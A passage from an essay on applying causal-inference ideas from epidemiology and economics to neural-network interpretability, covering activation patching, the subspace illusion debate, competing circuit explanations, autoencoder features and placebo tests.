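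There is a strong case for reporting the interaction in interpretability studies, partly because it takes little extra computation. Once a component has been noised, denoising it takes only one more patched run per prompt pair, plus an unpatched corrupted run that all components share. Readers who see a large interaction can tell that the component's apparent importance depends on the direction of patching. Switching from noising to denoising would not remove that dependence, as shown by the nine heads that denoising ranks too low.

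But different mechanisms can produce interactions of the same sign. L5H5 has a positive interaction because it raises the logit difference only when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. L10H7, which promotes the wrong name, also has a positive interaction, but because it lowers the logit difference less in that setting, by 1.25 instead of 1.61. Distinguishing between such cases requires the separate effects and often joint ablations. Researchers could feasibly test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but ablating pairs would still miss a function that any one of three heads can perform alone.

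## Well-defined variables and realistic interventions

An attention head's output is a list of numbers, so replacing it is a precise intervention. But researchers often want conclusions about something less precise, such as whether a model is being honest. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they study the effects of obesity or breastfeeding, and they impose two conditions on such studies. Consistency requires a treatment specific enough that how people come to receive it does not affect the outcome. Positivity requires that every kind of person in the study could receive each treatment being compared.

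### Does obesity shorten life?

Consistency means that if a person received treatment a, their observed outcome Y equals the potential outcome Y(a). It fails when "treatment a" covers several treatments with different effects. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that consistency fails in the many observational studies that report a strong effect of obesity on mortality.

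In *Paper 1*, Jones (2024) summarises their thought experiment. Three randomised trials try to lower mortality by reducing people's weight, the first through exercise, the second through diet and the third through both. All three lower body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) and mortality, but mortality differs between them. Each trial therefore measures the effect of its own programme. An observational study seems to provide a single effect of obesity only because it never specifies how the obese people would have lost weight. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* lists depression, cancer and amputation among the ways to lose weight.

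A vague treatment also makes confounding harder to handle. Researchers would have to adjust for everything that influences both weight and mortality, and some combinations of so many characteristics would include no obese people or no thin ones.

Other epidemiologists objected in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that this reasoning would stop researchers from treating high blood pressure or an inherited mutation as a cause. A reply, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, explained that the imagined intervention should be specific but need not be feasible.

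Pearl (2018) went further in a paper also called *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. In his framework, do(obesity = x) stands for an ideal intervention that sets obesity to x and changes nothing else except what responds to obesity. Diet and exercise give different results because they have side effects. Pearl compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, yet it makes sense to ask how pressure affects the ride.

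Overwriting an activation in a neural network is an ideal intervention in this sense. Consistency therefore holds for activations, but it can fail for the concepts that researchers attach to them.

### Many ways to raise "honesty"

Suppose a probe scores a model's honesty as a + b, the sum of two activations, and later layers compute the model's tendency to admit a mistake as 3a − b. A researcher can raise the honesty score by 2 in several ways:

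- Adding 2 to a raises the tendency by 6.
- Adding 2 to b lowers it by 2.
- Adding 1 to each raises it by 2.

Each of these interventions has a definite effect, but "raising honesty by 2" does not. People can reach the same BMI in ways that have opposite consequences, and the honesty score has the same problem.

Researchers can try to make a real model more honest in at least as many ways. They can increase the activation of an autoencoder feature, add the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest texts, copy an activation from another run, or ask the model to be honest. Joshi and colleagues give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question without a precise target. They also cite cases where a probe predicts a concept accurately, but pushing activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

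Epidemiologists would recommend naming the intervention, as in "adding this vector at layer 12 makes the model admit mistakes more often." The claim "honesty makes the model admit mistakes more often" is not well defined because it leaves out how honesty is changed. Pearl's alternative is an ideal intervention on honesty itself, but this requires knowing which internal state constitutes honesty, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

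### Choosing variables before measuring effects

Causal graphs, potential outcomes and indirect effects are all defined in terms of variables chosen beforehand. Causal inference has no theorem for deciding whether to describe a feature as honesty, formality or willingness to admit mistakes. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

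The statistician David Freedman made a similar point about social science in his 1991 essay "Statistical Models and Shoe Leather". His model of good research was John Snow's 1854 investigation of cholera in London. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household with water, and his findings supported his conclusion that the disease spread through water. Freedman thought statistical technique could not replace this kind of fieldwork, because researchers need to know how their data arose and what their variables mean.

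The equivalent in interpretability is reading examples. A team might release code that reproduces every number in its paper, but base the label "honesty" on a few texts that one person skimmed. The labelling then needs as much scrutiny as the code. The team could publish its definition of honesty, the labelled texts and the labelling instructions, so that other people could relabel a sample and compare. Labelling with a language model makes the procedure easier to repeat, but the model may make the same mistake each time.

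A more radical version of this argument holds that the choice of variables is irreducibly subjective. The best reply is that a label can be tested by prediction and intervention. A feature that represents honesty should be active on honest but informal texts and inactive on dishonest but formal ones. Raising its activation should make the model more honest on tasks unlike those used to find it. If several ways of raising it have similar effects, that is direct evidence that the differences between them don't matter. If their effects differ, the researcher can narrow the label.

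Both kinds of test are necessary because a neuron's activity can correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect when the model uses that concept. An earlier study found this when it checked GPT-4's written explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

This reply shows that labels are not arbitrary, but the scrutiny is still necessary because someone has to decide which test texts are honest and which rival labels to test.

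### Activations that no input produces

Positivity requires P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every treatment a and every combination l of characteristics in the population. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur et al., 2020) gives the example of mothers who cannot breastfeed for medical reasons. Including them in a study of breastfeeding would violate positivity. There are no data on what breastfeeding would do for their babies, and the question has no practical relevance for them.

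Full access to a model removes the problem of missing data, but if no input produces the patched activation, we may still learn little about how the model processes real inputs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce activations outside a model's natural range. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

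Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three popular methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace that represents a hypothesised variable, so that copying its contents from one run to another produces the output the hypothesis predicts. All three methods shifted activations away from their natural distribution, even when the interventions had the intended effect on the output.

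### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how such a shift can produce a misleading result. Suppose a component has two activations, (a, b), which are (1, 0) when Mary comes before John in the prompt and (−1, 0) when John comes first. Later layers depend only on b. The first activation is disconnected, meaning that it reflects the order of the names but has no effect. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every prompt. So the component plays no part in the model's use of name order.

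Now suppose a researcher patches from a Mary-first run into a John-first run along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The projection of (1, 0) onto v is 1/√2, and that of (−1, 0) is −1/√2.
2. The difference between these projections is √2.
3. The patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the John-first activation, giving (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The value of b is now 1, which no prompt produces. The output changes, so the diagonal seems to carry information about name order. Patching either activation alone would have no effect, because later layers don't use a and b is 0 in both runs. Patching both would give (1, 0), which also has no effect. Patching the diagonal changes the output only because it combines a's correlation with name order and b's influence on the output.

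Makelov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes the order of the names. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix converts into 768 outputs. The matrix's null space, the set of activation changes that have no effect on the MLP's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, so there are many disconnected directions that DAS could use.

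The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A patch that transfers the order of the names should reduce it by more than 100 per cent, giving the wrong name the higher logit.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

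In the MLP, patching the learned direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction in the null space. They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and that the residual stream direction was faithful to the model's computation.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. The paper proves that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes b by −1, which cancels the first diagonal's change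 of +1.

DAS training often rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. In one small model, the direction it learned just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, changing only the training objective, so that DAS tried to match the effect of replacing the whole input, removed most of the excess at this location. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with that of patching the whole activation. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation.

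### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Their main argument uses a network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, or x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues called the first patch faithful and the second illusory.

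Wu and colleagues applied the null-space test to the supposedly faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder gives an output of only 1.8. The direction would therefore fail the test it was supposed to pass.

This result depends on the length of the remainder. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, makes the patch give the full 5, although they write in their paper that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders therefore point the same way. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would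 swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything relevant. The logit difference can fall by half without changing any predictions, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference because several components often contribute to one behaviour, so three components that each removed half of the original difference could together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues fairly objected that such a direction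 may not work for any other facts.

A dormant pathway is a real property of the network, as Wu and colleagues say, but it shows only what the network would do under a particular patch. The claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP direction to track name order needs more evidence, and the result of patching the whole MLP counts against it. Makelov and colleagues therefore seem right about this direction, even though their null-space test does not reliably identify illusions in general.

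### Harmless and harmful shifts

Grant and colleagues consider a shift harmless to a claim if it doesn't change the computation the claim is about. For a layer with weights W and input h, this includes any shift v in the null space of W, since W(h + v) = Wh.

In the three-unit network, whether a shift is harmless can depend on the claim being tested. A natural run with input 5 has the hidden values (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is a harmless shift because only the first unit differs and it has no connection to the output. The diagonal patch gives (3, 2, 1), which produces the same output, but the dormant second unit now contributes 4 of the 5, although it contributes nothing in any natural run. This shift is harmless to a claim about the output but not to a claim about which unit carries the signal.

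Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a small network assigns an activation to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Adding the average difference between the classes to either B activation changes its classification to A. In one case, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on all four natural activations.

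Moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations removes the effect. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect came from the shift. That conclusion is too strong, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, and the network does not classify that average as A either.

The effects of a shift can also depend on context. In a version of the network with an added context variable, the same patch produces class A when that variable is below 0.75 and class C when it is higher. An unpatched network would not choose C for any value below 1. A researcher who tested the patch only at values below 0.75 would not notice the problem.

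To reduce this shift, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. If a patch should produce an activation that represents "Mary first" and "question", the method averages natural activations that have both properties and penalises the distance between the patched activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty reduced the measured shift from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. Its learned alignment also performed better when applied to a different set of classes.

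However, smaller shifts do not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for recognising harmful shifts. Their penalty also needs natural examples with the desired combination of properties, which is a form of positivity.

### Explanation and control

Steering a model means changing its activations to control its behaviour. A company that steers a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't need the change to resemble natural refusal, just as a useful drug may create a chemical state that never occurs in untreated people. Positivity should not be a requirement here, because the company can run the steered model and measure what it does. Unnatural activations are still a reason for more testing. As in the example with the context variable, a change can work on every test prompt and fail elsewhere, so the company needs to test a wide range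 of realistic prompts and look for side effects.

Successfully controlling a model's behavior is weak evidence for an explanation of that behavior. Makelov and colleagues showed that certain small edits to a model's weights are nearly equivalent to patching along one direction. Such an edit can make the model state a new fact by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that does not store the original fact. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

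Explanations have a different advantage, which Pearl (2019) illustrates with smoking in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising more easily than they can stop people from smoking, but the effect of an advertising ban depends on local culture, while the effect of smoking on cancer is a fairly stable biological fact. Knowing the effect of smoking therefore helps researchers predict the results of many policies, including untried ones. Pearl argues that this makes claims about ideal interventions testable.

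Similarly, an account of how a model's refusals normally arise could help predict its response to new prompts and interventions. A steering vector's test results are less useful for this. Researchers who want such an account should use realistic activations where they can, and check whether any remaining shift affects the mechanism they want to explain.

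## When several explanations fit the same model

Competing accounts of how a model refuses dangerous requests can predict the model's outputs equally well and hold up equally well under realistic interventions. Interpretability researchers sometimes call this a problem of identification, a word economists use for a different problem.

In economics, an effect is not identified if the data are compatible with several values of it, as in the job-training example when nobody has recorded motivation. Full access to a network removes this doubt about an effect's value, but conflicting accounts of the steps of a computation can still fit every effect that anyone has measured. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a component's indirect effect has one value, but that a large effect does not prove the mechanism is located there, because other components may be able to do the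 same job.

### Two algorithms with the same results

Suppose a network takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. One hidden unit, P, is 1 if at least one bit is 1. Another, Q, is 1 if both are. Two researchers agree on what P and Q compute but disagree about how the network combines them. One thinks the output is 1 when P is 1 and Q is 0, and the other thinks it is 1 whenever P and Q differ.

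| Run | P | Q | Prediction of "P and not Q" | Prediction of "P differs from Q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 1), Q set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1), P set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two accounts predict the same output for all four inputs. They also predict the same output if the researchers set Q to 0 or P to 1, whatever the input. Their predictions differ if the researchers set P to 0 on the input (1, 1), so running the network once with that change shows which account is right.

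That run puts the network in a state that no input produces, because both bits cannot be 1 unless at least one is. The disagreement therefore matters to someone who plans to edit the network, but not to someone who only wants to predict what the unmodified network does.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such competing explanations are by listing every candidate for very small networks. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They tested the two strategies that interpretability researchers generally follow.

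The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the observed activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. A match had to pass the intervention test used in causal abstraction. Both algorithms had matches that passed, 159 in total.

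The first total is so much larger partly because it comes from a weaker test. In another network of the same design, one circuit had 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in how they interpret the output neuron. That neuron takes input from two others, F and G, and computes "not F" in one interpretation and "G and not F" in the other. These disagree only when F and G are both 0, and no input produces that state. Setting both neurons to 0 would eliminate one of the two interpretations, as in the example with P and Q, but the first strategy doesn't intervene on the neurons it interprets.

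Some differences between algorithms are only notational. That second network matched four of the 56 formulas for XOR that the researchers listed. Two of these were "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons for corresponding steps, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on those neurons turns one formula into the other. The ambiguity about where a step happened was more substantial, because either of two neurons could stand for "at least one".

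These points reduce the counts but do not remove the problem. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had only one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Language models are far larger and perform far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from either trend.

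Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so the multiplicity does not depend on training. The finding is not a false positive, because these networks do compute the gate.

### Interchangeable neurons in language models

Two good circuits for the same behaviour are enough to show that neither is unique, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that both perform the indirect-object task with perfect accuracy but barely overlap (Jaccard index 0.041). It argues that much of the literature assumes, usually implicitly, that each behaviour has one privileged mechanism.

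In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a narrower question that can be answered exhaustively. Researchers at Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether others could have the same effect.

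The study used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone (who the main character is). The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

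Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer contained between one and eight neurons, so the full group was never necessary. For 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the logit of the final answer minus that of the intermediate answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where this margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen and describes the finding as exploratory.

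Additive effects alone could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and their effects add up. If the margin is 5.5, any six neurons will change the answer, so the group divides into two halves that are each sufficient. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but only the second group would seem to have an indispensable part. The measured effects were roughly additive, so whether sufficient subsets overlap is weak evidence about whether there is one mechanism or several.

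### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

The same question applies to the features that sparse autoencoders learn. The researcher decides how many features an autoencoder can learn, and a larger set may divide the same activations differently. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for red things and another for squares, while a larger one has a feature for red squares. Both sets of features can describe the activations well.

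Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By stitching together autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that the sets of features were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions learned by the first. Features from large autoencoders were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not indivisible.

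Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task. Choosing the size by task is reasonable for a practical tool, but it means that a claim such as "the model has a feature for red squares" describes the model and a particular autoencoder together.

### Mappings that do the network's work

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. But such a story can pass the test for causal abstraction if the mapping between the network and the simpler model meant to explain it is flexible enough.

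Consider a network that computes a × b + c. Its first layer only stores the three numbers, and later layers do the multiplication and addition. A researcher wrongly believes the first layer contains the product a × b. On the inputs 2, 3 and 1, the network outputs 7. To test the hypothesis, the researcher replaces the supposed product with 20, its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The hypothesis predicts an output of 20 + 1 = 21.

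With an unrestricted mapping, the prediction comes true. The mapping reads a and b from the layer and multiplies them to obtain the "stored" product. To change this product to 20, it replaces a and b in the layer with 4 and 5. The later layers then compute 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. The hypothesis passes, although the mapping did the multiplication that the researcher attributed to the first layer.

Under assumptions they consider reasonable, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any neural network and any algorithm, some mapping aligns the two. Researchers who place no limits on the mapping therefore learn nothing from causal abstraction about how a network works.

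Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which would reject the false hypothesis because no direction in the first layer contains the product. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions. A linear mapping will miss any variable that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A successful causal abstraction is therefore evidence for an algorithm only given an assumption about how the network encodes information.

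### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also differ without implying different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They took the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran a circuit search three times in every condition for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

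Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search with different samples of words. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366. This low overlap at first suggested that the circuits were specialised by frequency, but circuits for the same band, found with different samples, overlapped only slightly more, with an index of 0.385. That small difference was statistically reliable, though.

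The researchers then tested each circuit on the other conditions. In the largest model, the circuits averaged 88 per cent accuracy on the condition they came from and 86 per cent on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A shorter version of the study on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits differed in structure but transferred well.

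The averages hide one sizeable difference in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. The agreement task supports this explanation, since the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

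A test can only support the claim that a model uses a single mechanism if it would have detected two. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or give an answer memorised during training, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits found for the two rules in these models had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches under the same rule. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

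Another experiment in the study is less convincing. The researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the other prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. But the replacement worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The replacement would also work if two different mechanisms wrote their answers in the same format.

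The study gives good evidence that frequency bands do not have separate mechanisms for copying, but it doesn't establish that the models have only one route for the task. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that several independent routes could produce similar results, and that ruling this out would require ablating multiple circuits.

Testing circuits on each other's inputs is a useful way to decide which structural differences matter. By this standard, some of the subject-verb circuits that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found differed in function.

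### Restricting explanations or adding interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why a model can have several explanations. The first is underspecification, where the permitted explanations are too flexible for the evidence to distinguish between them, as with unrestricted mappings. The remedy is to permit fewer explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the model contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The remedy is to test more interventions.

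Restricting explanations may not help with overdetermination. In the OR circuit, for example, A and B both copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output. A circuit containing only A reproduces the model's behaviour when B is ablated to zero, and a circuit containing only B does so when A is ablated. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie, and no rule that treats A and B equally can break it because their roles are identical.

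Two additional interventions distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B eliminates the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. More generally, if some permitted explanation fits every intervention exactly, adding interventions can reduce the number that fit but cannot increase it.

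Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons to zero in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities. The neurons might have carried information about the particular city or supplied a constant signal that every answer required. Replacing their values with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect, which supports the second explanation.

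Interpretability researchers can carry out any intervention on a network, but they often don't know which one would distinguish between the competing explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

A preference for simple explanations only partly solves even the problem of underspecification. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron. Researchers who consider only linear mappings or small circuits are also making an assumption about the network. If they consider only two algorithms and one fits, they have not shown that the network uses it, because a third might fit equally well.

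### Living with several explanations

Researchers could instead report an equivalence class, the set of all explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. For the OR circuit under ordinary ablation tests, they would report that either pathway is sufficient. Causal inference researchers do something similar when they publish bounds on an effect they cannot identify, as Andrews and Didelez did for knee surgery.

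A list of 45,543 explanations would be little use, so a report also needs to describe what the surviving explanations have in common. It could list the connections that recur across repeated searches. However, some circuits may lack a connection only because another can take its place, so this summary can omit parts that the model normally uses.

On a more pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this as a precedent for accepting incompatible explanations.

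The comparison works only if the explanations agree about everything that matters for their intended use, and tests on a limited set of prompts and interventions cannot guarantee that they do. Suppose a company wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model that has two pathways, either of which is enough to produce it. An explanation that mentions only one pathway may predict every output of the unmodified model, but deleting that pathway would leave the ability intact, so the company needs to know about all the sufficient pathways.

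Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on the claim. One working circuit is enough to show that a circuit can perform a task, but anyone who claims that the model performs the task through this circuit and no other has to rule out the alternatives. The second claim follows from the view that a network implements one true algorithm for researchers to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that supporters of this view need evidence that singles out one algorithm, though it does not reject the view itself.

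### What causal representation learning proves

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning that studies when researchers can recover hidden causes from data. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the field usually assumes that interpretable variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(c). It looks for conditions under which the data determine how to recover c from x.

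Without such conditions, the true causes cannot be recovered. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution, and a researcher observes a mixture of them. The variables u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. Even with an unlimited sample, the researcher cannot tell whether the true causes are c₁ and c₂ or u and v.

Data from an intervention can distinguish between these explanations. If the intervention doubles the variance of c₁ and leaves c₂ unchanged, the covariance of u and v becomes (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, while c₁ and c₂ remain independent. A researcher who knows that the causes are independent with and without the intervention can therefore reject u and v as the causes.

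Even then, the data do not determine the order of the causes or their units. Identification results in this field also typically recover the variables only up to permutation and rescaling. In interpretability, such a result would give researchers a set of separate features, but they would still have to work out which one, if any, represents honesty.

The guarantees usually require data from several different interventions on the causes. Sparse shift autoencoders, one method based on this theory, use pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to permutation and rescaling.

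Nobody has shown that trained language models meet these assumptions in general. The theory assumes a true set of causes behind the data, but interpretability researchers have no list of the true concepts to check their results against. Natural texts also tend to differ in several concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question whether the assumptions hold in practice, and whether recovery up to permutation and rescaling is enough for the task. Méloux and colleagues warn that the necessary constraints may be unrealistic.

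Full access to the model helps with only part of this problem. Researchers can write pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and they can intervene on a recovered feature to check whether the model uses it. As with probes, they need this check even if the theorem's assumptions hold. But they cannot read the true list of concepts from the model's program, and they can write pairs only for concepts they have already thought of.

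## Placebo tests and known-answer tests

Some interpretability methods, such as causal abstraction with unrestricted mappings, can return a convincing explanation even when the network doesn't contain the mechanism described. Researchers can check a method for this problem by running it on cases where they already know the answer. A placebo test uses a case where there is no effect, and a known-answer test uses one where researchers have established a specific effect or mechanism in some other way.

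### Placebo tests in economics and epidemiology

According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), placebo analyses are the supplementary check that economists use most. The researcher repeats the main analysis with a placebo outcome, which the treatment cannot have affected, and sees whether the estimate is close to zero.

In the job-training example, a suitable placebo outcome is employment in the year before the course. Suppose 70 per cent of the highly motivated people and 30 per cent of the others had jobs that year. Of the 100 people who later enrolled, 80 were motivated, so 56 + 6 = 62 had jobs, compared with 14 + 24 = 38 of the 100 who did not enrol. The course cannot have caused this 24-point gap, because it had not yet begun. Motivation had the same influence on employment in both years, so the original comparison was also biased by 24 points and gave an effect of 34 points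 instead of 10. Comparing people who enrolled with those who did not, separately within each motivation group, reduces the placebo gap to zero.

A placebo treatment resembles the real one but should not affect the outcome. In the 1990s, economists debated why workers who used computers earned more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke reported in 1997 that German workers who used pencils, or who sat down at work, also earned considerably more. Pencils are unlikely to raise wages that much, so computer users probably earned more at least partly because of who they were and what jobs they had.

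Researchers can also run a placebo test on a different population. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, illustrates this with a study of Russian television in Ukraine. Areas with better reception of Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties. Among satellite television owners, who did not depend on this reception, its quality was unrelated to support for Russia.

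Epidemiologists call placebo outcomes and treatments negative controls, a term that Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised in 2010. In one study they discussed, influenza vaccination seemed to protect elderly people from pneumonia and death, but it also seemed to protect them from injuries, which a vaccine cannot prevent. The likely explanation was that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

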